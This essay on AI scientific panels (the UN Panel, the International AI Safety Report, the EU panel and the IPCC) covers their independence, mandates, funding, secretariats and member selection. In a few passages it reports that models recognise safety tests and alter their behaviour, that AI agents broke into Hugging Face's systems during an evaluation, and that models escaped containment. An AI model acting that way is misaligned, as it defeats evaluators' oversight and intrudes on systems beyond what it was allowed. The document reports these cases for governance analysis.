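# Scientific expert panels on AI risk: how to keep them independent and out of policy advice

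## What a scientific panel on AI is for, and which panels exist

A scientific panel on AI is a group of experts appointed by a government or an international body to assess what existing research shows about what AI systems can do, what harm they cause or might cause, how certain the findings are, and where specialists disagree. The United Nations and the European Union each have one. A third group, whose chair was appointed by the British government, writes the International AI Safety Report. All three are young, and they are usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has done similar work on the climate since 1988.

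Governments want these panels because they have trouble getting information about AI through their usual channels. In its first report, published in July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of those models and hold much of the evidence about them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which grew out of an expert workshop, points out that nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what current systems can do, and that developers withhold much of it for commercial reasons. Researchers also release a lot of important work without peer review because they want it to have an effect quickly. A ministry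 that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous therefore relies on the company that sells it or on whichever outside expert it happens to consult, and a ministry in another country may consult someone who believes the opposite.

The speed of AI progress makes this worse. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. If that held, the tasks would get three to eight times longer between annual reports. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, they would get more than a thousand times longer even at the slower rate. The panel's members call the result an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers need evidence before they decide, but by the time they have it, the decision may come too late.

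Drawing on experience with climate change, biodiversity and radiation, Pouget and colleagues argue that international coordination requires a shared account of the evidence, though such an account doesn't guarantee coordination. That seems about right. Two governments that accept the same account of how much AI helps an amateur build a biological weapon can still want different laws, but they can debate those laws without also disputing the evidence.

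### Assessment, advice and regulation

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of what existing research shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree. For example, an assessment might say that some current models can tell a safety test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes the tests less reliable. The International AI Safety Report (2026) team announced a similar finding in February 2026.

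Policy advice is a recommendation that someone take a particular measure, such as "Governments should require developers to let outside testers examine a model before its release." Regulation is the measure itself, with the force of law, such as "A developer that releases a model without outside testing pays a fine."

The sentence about safety tests is right or wrong depending on the evidence. Anyone who goes on to recommend mandatory outside testing also needs a view on how much delay a given amount of safety is worth and who should pay for it, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority on that. This is the main reason why sponsors write a restriction into the mandate. The UN Panel's formula is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means that the panel informs decisions without saying which ones to take. (Scholars have long disagreed about whether an expert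 who lays out a menu of options has already stepped over the line.)

The arrangement is older than the climate panel. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace it to the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. The committee evaluates sources of radiation, exposures and effects, but leaves setting standards and enforcing rules to regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which use its findings. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with preserving the committee's scientific authority for nearly seven decades. That is plausible, but there is no similar committee that did both jobs and lost its authority, so other things they mention, such as steady money from the UN's regular budget, could also explain it.

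### The panels

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now take part. Its scientists work in groups that assess published research on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation. One round of reports takes five to seven years. Each report opens with a summary for policymakers, which the governments approve line by line. Velasco and colleagues describe the IPCC's assessments as the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement.

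Governments created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 to do for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for the climate. It has a standing Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25 members and calls on wider networks of experts for particular assessments, which take about three years. Its assessments draw on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as peer-reviewed research.

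The UN's first expert group on AI was a policy body. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023 to examine how countries might cooperate on governing the technology, and it finished in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, so the present UN Panel, which may not prescribe policy, began as a policy recommendation. In *AI panel races against time*, a speech to the new panel's first meeting, Guterres (2026) described the advisory body's work as policy-oriented and the panel's as scientific.

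The International AI Safety Report came out of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. With the support of 28 countries and the EU, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a report on the state of the science. It covers only general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models) and concentrates on risks and ways to reduce them. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. An update followed in October 2025 because the writers thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* recounts. The second edition, some 220 pages by more than 100 experts, appeared on 3 February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), 29 nations,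 the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel for that edition. The secretariat, the staff who organise the work, is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The General Assembly created the UN Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve three-year terms, as Guterres announced in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel must give the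 Assembly an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, and it may add thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, according to the panel's *FAQ*. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the start in Geneva of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum the report was meant to inform. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal) broke into the company Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The next annual report is for the second Global Dialogue, which is scheduled for New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

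The EU's scientific panel has a different job, much closer to regulation. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed its 60 experts for two-year terms to support enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists their subjects as general-purpose models, systemic risks, the classification of models, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. Members can also alert the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, to a systemic risk. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, they contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent incidents in which models had escaped containment. The panel first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second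 regular meeting* reports that members were then still scoping their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* also lists him as a member of the EU panel. This is not improper, and few people have his standing. But it makes agreement among the three bodies weaker confirmation than agreement among three panels with no members in common.

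### Who has the last word on the text

A panel's sponsor is the government or international body that creates it and usually chooses its members, funds it or houses its staff. A sponsor can choose individuals and then leave the text to them. The members serve in a personal capacity, meaning they do not represent a government or employer or take instructions from one, and they decide when a report is final. The UN Panel works this way. Its members had full discretion over the content of their first report, which they describe as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every point. No UN official reviews or approves the findings.

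The International AI Safety Report is a variant centred on its chair. Pouget and colleagues note that Britain gave him full editorial control over the first edition. The government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel advise him by commenting on drafts, but he and the writers decide on the text. If a disagreement persists, the writers can record a dissent in the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice. Members of the EU's panel also serve in a personal capacity, but much of their work goes to a regulator as advice on open cases.

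The IPCC and IPBES are intergovernmental panels. Each is governed by a plenary, a meeting of all the member governments, which helps define the questions, decides the rules of procedure and approves the summary for policymakers. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, stresses in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that experts at both bodies remain responsible for assessing the evidence and drafting the reports. But governments can delay or reword the summary, which is the part most ministers will read.

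The case for the plenary is that governments find it awkward to deny a sentence they have agreed to, and that officials learn the subject while they argue about it. But the process takes years and leads to compromise wherever the evidence leaves room for it. Individuals can publish a report within months without softening anything, but governments that took no part in it can ignore it without consequence.

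### Independence from whom

Sponsors and journalists tend to call a panel "independent" without saying what it is independent of. Guterres was unusually specific in his speech to the UN Panel, saying he wants its assessments to be "independent of any government, company or institution, including the United Nations". A panel is independent of states if no government can instruct its members or change its text. It is independent of industry if the companies it assesses neither employ its members nor decide what evidence they see. It is independent of its sponsor if the body that created it, and the staff that body provides, cannot steer the agenda or the drafting.

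A panel can have one of these without the others. The UN Panel is well protected against states. Oweke recalls that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide its administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's protection against industry is weaker, although nearly everyone supported it. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges further links between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's claim, and having ties to a donor is different from being employed by an AI company.

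No group of governments approves the International AI Safety Report, and its experts have full discretion over the content. But the British government alone commissioned it, wrote its procedures without negotiating them, and houses its secretariat in an institute whose own work falls within the report's subject. British officials would therefore have had the opportunity to change the text, though that doesn't show they did. A government already inclined to distrust the report is likely to bring this up.

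The question of the EU panel's independence is mostly about who sets its agenda. The AI Office tells members which of its priorities need scientific input, and members may propose their own topics "for discussion with the AI Office", in the Commission's words. An expert can be free to answer as she sees fit and still have little say over the questions. That is probably the right arrangement for a body meant to help a regulator, but it would be a bad one for a body meant to tell the world what the evidence shows.

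The IPCC's position is nearly the reverse of the UN Panel's. Governments have formal control over its summaries, but its evidence comes largely from peer-reviewed literature, and no small group of firms controls access to that literature the way AI developers control data about their newest models. Developers' control of that data limits what membership rules can do for an AI panel. Even a panel with no industry employees would depend on companies for much of its evidence, and Pouget and colleagues warn that commercial competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could influence what the companies choose to share.

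### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Independence is one source of a panel's authority, but an independent panel can still achieve nothing. The standard account of what else a panel needs is *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), in which Cash, Clark and colleagues name three qualities. Information is credible if the evidence and reasoning are technically sound. It is relevant, or "salient" in their terms, if it bears on a choice the decision-maker faces. It is legitimate if the people it affects regard the process behind it as fair, because those who ran it were unbiased and took account of differing interests and beliefs. Cash and colleagues argue that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise all three together, since a serious lack of one can undermine the other two. For example, a technically sound report is useless if it arrives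 after the vote or if much of the world regards it as another side's propaganda.

The research behind this consists of case studies. A 2002 companion paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues draws on water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. Such cases can show how a forecast or a fish stock estimate came to be used or ignored in a particular place, but not how much legitimacy makes up for a given loss of credibility. Applying them to AI is an analogy, though it seems a fair one, because the trade-offs the paper describes appear in AI panels almost at once.

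A panel that relied only on peer-reviewed research would gain credibility but lose relevance, because it would miss the newest results and everything that companies keep private. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident leans toward relevance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, describes an "advance unedited version" that the panel released as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, when it would be very useful to them. Thematic briefs also go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Oweke points out, so the panel is risking some credibility to be early, which will have been worthwhile if the brief holds up.

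Legitimacy conflicts with both of the others. When more governments take part, more of them recognise the result as theirs, but the work takes longer and there is more pressure to change any sentence that one of them dislikes, especially where authors have to state how likely an uncertain outcome is. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions of climate impacts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

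Choosing a report's subject raises the same difficulty before drafting begins. Some governments most want a report on the dangers of the most advanced systems. Many poorer countries, as well as China and France, worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI, and Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow focus on risk to frustrate them. The UN Panel's broader mandate addresses that concern, but it also requires 40 people to cover seven domains, from agriculture to child safety, every year.

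The qualities don't always conflict. For instance, a recorded dissent can make a report seem more credible to specialists, who know about the disagreement, and fairer to the dissenter.

Pouget and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no single body could meet all these demands, and proposed two. The UN would run a slow, broad process modeled on the IPCC, with governments deeply involved, while independent scientists hosted elsewhere would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and also forgo the legitimacy that the UN's universal membership can confer. A year later the General Assembly created something close to this. The worry about dilution looks mistaken so far, since the UN Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the loss of human control over AI and discussed it bluntly, though one brief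 is thin evidence. The worry about legitimacy is still open, because governments have not had to approve any of the UN Panel's text and so are not obliged to stand by it.

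## Setting the mandate, the money and the secretariat

Before a panel has any members, its sponsor decides what it may study, who pays for it and who runs its secretariat. Each decision gives the sponsor some influence over the findings, even if nobody edits a draft. The UN Panel is the best case to study because governments negotiated its terms through a series of public drafts in 2025.

### What resolution 79/325 fixes and what it omits

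The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known by its number, 79/325, created both the panel and the Global Dialogue. The panel must write an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research, and present it at the Dialogue. It may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs meet the Assembly up to twice a year to give an update and "hear views". At its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue.

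Limiting the panel to existing research keeps it cheap and stops it from competing with laboratories and national safety institutes. But the panel can't commission a study when it finds a gap, and the resolution doesn't oblige companies to give it data. If nobody has published on how well a model's safeguards work in Hausa, the panel can only report that this is unknown. Members seem to interpret the limit loosely, though. Their brief on the Hugging Face incident came out within months, when there can have been little formal research on it.

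Excluding military AI from the panel's mandate is awkward because criminals and armies can use the same model to look for vulnerabilities in software. The panel can assess criminal use but must leave out military use, even where the evidence about the model is identical.

The continuation clause gives governments some leverage. The first members' terms run until early 2029, so the Assembly can consider the panel's future about halfway through those terms, a few months after the second annual report. Members who want the panel to survive will write their reports knowing this. But the resolution has no expiry date, so the panel presumably continues if the Assembly does nothing.

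Governments wrote no rules of procedure for the UN Panel. Oweke, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that they couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of political expediency. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves and then apply them. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary writes the rules.

Governments also did not settle who chooses the subjects of the annual report. The resolution lets the panel pick the topics of its briefs but has no equivalent clause for the annual report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that an outsider can't tell whether the panel sets its own agenda.

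The resolution gives nobody the power to approve the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but it doesn't rule approval out. The assurance that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings comes from the panel's FAQ and press releases. There is no sign that the UN has done either in practice. Still, a web page is easier to change than a resolution, and the panel would be safer if it put the same assurance in its published rules.

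This vagueness lets the experts invent procedures that suit a fast-moving subject, but it also means they write the rules that bind them. Oweke points out that most of the 40 experts don't know UN politics and procedure and that they meet mainly online, so they will probably ask the secretariat what the rules allow.

### How the text changed during 2025

Governments started with a more ambitious mandate. Under the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of early consultations dated 28 February, the panel would have watched for emerging developments, issued early warnings and started its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The Dialogue could have suggested subjects for the panel to assess.

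Costa Rica and Spain, which ran the negotiations, followed with a first full draft on 19 March. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, describes two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to define the research areas and oversee every output, and the Assembly would elect another 40 people to contribute. The panel's mandate, which the business federation ICC (2025) reproduced in its comments on the draft, covered AI's "capabilities" as well as its risks and impacts, and included identifying "model biases".

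The next draft, of 15 May, gave the panel its strongest link to governments. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), this draft merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and added a "Plenary on AI", a body under the Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. The plenary would also elect half the members of the committee that chose the experts.

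Twenty days later, governments dropped the plenary in the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, keeping only one conversation a year between the panel and the Assembly. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) dates this text to 4 June and notes that it has fewer details than earlier versions. The revision includes the word "non-prescriptive", which is missing from CADE's summary of the May draft. If the word was new, governments gave up their channel into the panel and limited what the panel could tell them in the same draft, which looks like a trade but may be a coincidence.

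The last changes were smaller. In the third revision, the UN General Assembly's negotiators raised the number of exchanges to two a year and required donors' contributions to be public. They also made a review in the 82nd session optional, whereas the June draft had required one. In the fourth revision, they extended the military exclusion from the resolution to the panel's activities and dropped a promise to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The final text restored that promise.

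This back-and-forth fits Oweke's account, in which developing countries wanted a light link to governments and the Global North refused any link at all. The final text is much closer to the Northern position, since governments can give the co-chairs their views twice a year, but the co-chairs can ignore them.

Northern countries argue that scientists lose credibility once governments can pressure them. That is true, but closing the formal channel doesn't stop governments from trying to influence a panel. They can still nominate candidates, offer money or speak privately to a member, and rich countries with large diplomatic services are better at all of these. A plenary would at least have put the pressure on the record. The developing countries' version also had a drawback, because a body that starts by giving "input" twice a year can easily come to expect its input to appear in the report.

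Some of the February ambitions have returned without a vote. The panel's FAQ describes the panel as an "early-warning system", a function the resolution doesn't mention. The word "capabilities" was also dropped from the mandate, but the panel reports on AI capabilities at length, and it could hardly assess the risks of AI without doing so.

### A council of states, or a single chair

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) responded to the March draft with *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They tried to give governments real input without giving any one of them a veto. The Assembly would elect 40 member states to an advisory council for three-year terms. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report, drawing on four working groups of similar size.

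The council would approve the list of experts and the report, and make recommendations on the budget. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 of the 40 states) voted to change it, but any state could add a footnote recording its dissent. At the IPCC, where governments decide by consensus, a single country can hold up a sentence. The two-thirds rule would prevent this, so the report could still come out every year.

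The weak point is the vote on the whole report, which also needs two-thirds. Fourteen states couldn't amend a sentence, but they could block the report, and by threatening to do so they might get wording they lacked the votes for. If the council mirrored the Assembly's membership, the 134 developing countries that negotiated together in 2025 would hold about 28 seats, just enough to amend any sentence outright over the experts' objections. They might never vote together on a technical finding, but diplomats from developed countries would know that they could.

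Morse and colleagues point to the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, where councils of 36 and 35 states oversee highly technical work. But the nuclear agency's board approves safety standards, and adopting a standard is a decision rather than a scientific finding. States can sensibly adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, but it would be odd for them to settle a factual question that way, such as whether AI models can recognise a safety test.

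Britain avoided all of this with the International AI Safety Report by leaving the text to a single chair, Yoshua Bengio. The interim edition appeared six months after the Bletchley summit. The UN panel's first report came 21 months after governments promised the panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. But the British method depends heavily on one person and one government. If Britain stopped commissioning the report or chose a weak successor to Bengio, other countries could complain, but they have no vote on either decision.

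### The American objections

The United States did not force a vote when the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, but six months later it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, who called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She also said that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent" way the UN had chosen the members.

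The overreach argument fits the Dialogue better than the panel, which can't dictate anything. But governments created both in the same resolution, and they want more than talk from the Dialogue. The third draft provided for a separate resolution on AI governance, and the fourth for a negotiated declaration. In the final text, governments are to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The panel's report feeds into that process, so an American official who dislikes where the process is heading has some reason to object at the start.

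The resolution's text gives less support to the worry about authoritarian influence. Russia and China voted for the panel and have nationals on it, but the resolution gives no government a say over the findings. A country with this worry should prefer the 2025 outcome to a plenary or an Oxford-style council, both of which would probably have given China a formal vote.

The American government voted against the panel, but a majority of the Assembly was enough to appoint it, and two American academics are members. The government is not on the panel's list of donors, however. It also oversees the companies that make most of the leading models, and it has no reason to encourage them to cooperate with a body it voted against. The panel can still work from published evidence, but it will find it harder to get unpublished evidence.

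The United States reportedly withheld its support from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report as well. Concern about UN overreach can't explain that decision, because Britain commissions the report. The report was still published because neither the chair's authority nor the staff depended on American consent. A UN body is more vulnerable to a large country's hostility because its terms return to the General Assembly for review, though the United States has no veto there and would need many more allies than it found in February 2026.

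### Signs of a captured mandate

A sponsor may have captured a panel through its mandate even if all the panel's findings are accurate. The evidence would be in the panel's choice of subjects. For example, several reports in a row might omit a topic that embarrasses the sponsor, although research on it keeps growing. Or the panel might publish a brief soon after a powerful government asked for one at the Assembly, with no other reason for the timing.

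Innocent causes can produce the same patterns. Tucker and colleagues found that the UN Panel's first report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. They attribute this to the research interests of prominent members, whose integrity they say they don't doubt. The panel may also have weighed the subjects and judged catastrophic risk the most pressing. The incident at Hugging Face that summer makes that judgement easier to defend. But readers can't tell whether a sponsor steered the report, a few members dominated it or the panel ranked the subjects honestly unless the panel publishes which topics people proposed, who proposed them and why it turned some down. The panel could do this in a page or two per report.

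### Who pays

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which in UN language means no new funds, and encouraged voluntary contributions from states, foundations, financial institutions and the private sector. The resolution allows an AI developer to pay for the panel that assesses its models, as long as the contribution is public.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first report named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. The secretariat thanked them for "financial and in-kind contributions" and said the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues note that the secretariat did not publish the amounts, the split between cash and in-kind help, or any conditions. That arguably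 falls short of the resolution, since contributions are hardly public when their size is undisclosed.

Tucker and colleagues rightly stress that this is not evidence of capture. They also find it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries gets money from three rich governments and a technology fortune. But it is hard to find anyone in this field with no connections. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, and the site that published their article has received grants from Omidyar. The article discloses both connections. Itemised accounts would help readers check allegations such as Ahmed's about the panel's donor ties.

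Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool rather than earmark their money for specific uses. Earmarking lets a ministry tell its parliament exactly what it bought, and some donors wouldn't give otherwise. The resolution suggests travel support for participants from developing countries, which is a fairly harmless earmark. Paying for a particular brief or a drafter's salary is riskier because it connects a donor to the text.

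An invented budget shows how much the choice matters. In it, a panel costs $4 million a year and four donors pay for it. The last column gives the least the panel could spend and still publish an annual report.

| Item | Full cost ($ million) | Donor, if earmarked | Bare minimum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting staff | 1.6 | A | 1.2 |
| Meetings and travel | 1.2 | B | 0.8 |
| Translation and publication | 0.7 | C | 0.3 |
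| Thematic briefs | 0.5 | D | 0 |
| Total | 4.0 | | 2.3 |

Now suppose donor A withdraws, leaving $2.4 million. If the donors earmarked their money, the panel can still hold meetings and hire translators, but it has nobody to draft the report, so the work stops. If they pooled it, the panel can still publish the report by giving up the briefs and most of the translations. Under earmarking, even donor D, who provides an eighth of the budget, can end the briefs, the panel's quickest product, by withdrawing. With pooled money, the members would decide where to make that cut.

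Pooling protects the work from a donor's withdrawal only if the remaining contributions plus any reserve cover the minimum. If A had been paying $2 million of the $4 million, the other donors' $2 million would fall $300,000 short, and the report would stop under either arrangement. With these costs, a panel without a reserve shouldn't let any donor supply more than $1.7 million, or 42.5% of the budget. The UN Panel hasn't published its donors' shares, so an outsider can't check whether its work would survive a withdrawal. A donor could also influence the staff without withdrawing, because they can do the same subtraction and may become careful on their own.

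The IPCC comes close to the pooled model. Governments pay voluntarily into a common trust fund, and the plenary agrees the fund's budget. The sums are small because the scientists work unpaid. Folha de Pernambuco's *ONU aprova orçamento para relatórios climáticos, mas não o seu calendário* reports that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget of 10 million Swiss francs, which lets the scientists meet and continue their work.

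The fight over that budget shows that pooling money reduces a donor's power over any one product but gives governments that can block the shared budget more power over all of them. Dozens of countries in Europe, Africa and the Pacific wanted the next reports from 2028, in time for a review of climate policies, while a group led by Saudi Arabia, India and Russia wanted to wait until 2029. An October meeting ended without agreement on the timetable or the money. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* cites a French diplomatic source who said that the countries opposed to 2028 first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave up when a coalition from five continents formed against them and China joined the majority. The source is from one side of the dispute, but the account is plausible. Governments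 put off the decision on dates until March.

The UN Panel has no plenary that could do this to it, but it depends on individual donors, and two people on its secretariat's staff list work on "Fundraising & Logistics". Regular UN funding like the radiation committee's would reduce that dependence, but governments would have to vote for it and would then argue about it in the UN's budget negotiations.

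Donor influence would leave few traces in a finished report, so an outsider would have to compare the accounts with the list of publications. A brief on a donor's favourite subject would be suspicious if it appeared soon after the donor's payment, as would a finding about a donor's own industry that became milder between a draft and the final text while a grant was up for renewal. Help in kind needs particular attention because it can include staff on loan, and a government employee who helps with drafting may influence a report more than a large cheque. One coincidence proves little, but several in the same direction would justify asking for the correspondence.

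### Who runs the office

Panel members have other jobs, so the secretariat handles the day-to-day work of arranging meetings, keeping the timetable and circulating drafts. Someone who controls these tasks can influence a report without writing any of it, for example by scheduling a difficult chapter for the last hour of a meeting.

Oweke reports that governments wanted to protect the panel from the UN, where bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for shrinking donor money. He describes these bodies lobbying governments to strengthen their mandates and giving advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the digital office), which itself works on AI policy.

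The drafts support what he said. In March the negotiators named the digital office as one source of staff, along with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. By June they had removed all three names and referred only to "system-wide capacities". The third revision added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings many UN bodies together, and the final text kept that wording.

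The digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The July report lists 21 staff, including Amandeep Gill, who leads them and heads the digital office. Nine of the 21 belong to that office, including everyone responsible for coordination, fundraising and communications. Three are drafters from the UN University, a research institute within the UN system. The other nine are rapporteurs from UNESCO, ITU, the human rights office, the industrial development organisation and the peacekeeping department.

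The Secretary-General can say he followed the resolution, since 12 of the 21 come from elsewhere and nothing in the text excludes the digital office. Using that office was also practical because it had already supported the High-Level Advisory Body, which Morse and colleagues count as a success. The panel had about three months to produce its first report, and a new office would have spent much of that time hiring. But if Oweke is right about what governments wanted, they did not state it clearly enough in the resolution to get it.

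The panel's main protection is a good rule about whom its three drafters answer to, and other panels could easily copy it. The drafters answer to the panel on a report's content and language, and to the UN University on administrative matters. So if a digital office official tells a drafter to soften a paragraph, the drafter can refuse and refer the request to the co-chairs, and the official has no power over the drafter's job. The drafters do still have to follow the secretariat's timelines and share what they produce with it.

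The rule has gaps, though. The drafters share their text, so the digital office can see drafts and comment on them informally. The rule also doesn't cover the nine rapporteurs. If they kept the record of the panel's discussions, as rapporteurs usually do, staff from agencies with their own AI programmes helped decide which points reached the drafters. Governments wanted the secretariat to provide only administrative and logistical help, but its official role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". Its influence therefore depends largely on how often a busy panel requests such support.

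Tucker and colleagues call for a clear firewall between the scientific work and the digital office. A workable version could put the rapporteurs under the same rule as the drafters, keep a log of every comment that UN officials make on a draft, and have the co-chairs appoint the head of the secretariat. The log is probably the most useful, because it makes officials think about what they'd be happy to see published while still allowing comments, some of which will catch real mistakes.

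Much the same arguments apply to the International AI Safety Report's secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's staff know the subject and, having helped produce the first edition, know how to produce another. Morse and colleagues value this continuity so much that they wanted an established institution behind each of their four working groups, with the British institute supporting the one on capabilities and risks. Experts serve for a couple of years and some leave early because of the workload, so somebody has to remember how the last report was written. This continuity is also a danger, because staff who outlast every author gradually become the people who know how things are done. Bengio's control over the text is a check on this, but its strength depends on how closely he can supervise so many authors.

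Capture by a secretariat would probably show first in the panel's wording. Phrases from the host's own strategy papers would turn up in the report, or the press release would be firmer than the findings. One sentence to check is in the September press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which states that the brief suggests AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". The UN exists to provide collective security, and the press contacts on the release are digital office staff. The experts may well have reached this view themselves, since the Hugging Face incident would lead many people to it. With a published log of comments, readers could check whether the sentence came from a member or from the office.

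## Choosing the members

Whoever chooses a panel's members can influence its findings without editing its report. A panel of machine-learning engineers and a panel of labour law specialists could assess the same research honestly and still disagree about which harms to cover first. Sponsors have divided the power to choose members in different ways.

| Panel | Who puts names forward | Who decides |
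|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Anyone, through an open call; governments may also nominate | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain for the chair; about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN for the advisers | Britain for the chair; each nominating body for its own adviser |
| EU panel | Anyone, through an open call | The European Commission |
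| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations | A bureau of scientists whom governments elect |

### Who decides on each route

Governments elect the IPCC's bureau and nominate experts for each report, but no government can appoint its own candidate to a chapter team. The weakness is that a government can decline to nominate a good scientist who has annoyed it. The scientist then needs an observer organisation to nominate them.

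Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report and asked other governments to nominate advisers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists the first nominees, who include Canada's chief science adviser and a professor from the University of São Paulo. It also states that nominees are expected to "share and promote the findings" at home, so part of their role is to represent a text they don't control. A weak adviser would do much less harm under this arrangement than a weak chair.

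The EU's call, which closed on 14 September 2025, was stricter about who could apply. The European Commission wanted 60 people who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and were independent of any AI provider. It reserved 80% of the places for experts from EU and EFTA countries. The forum post *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel* encouraged researchers from outside Europe to apply for the remaining places, of which there were up to 12. A regulator is well placed to choose its own advisers because it knows which skills it lacks. But it may also prefer people who already agree with it, and nobody outside the Commission has to approve the choice.

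### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

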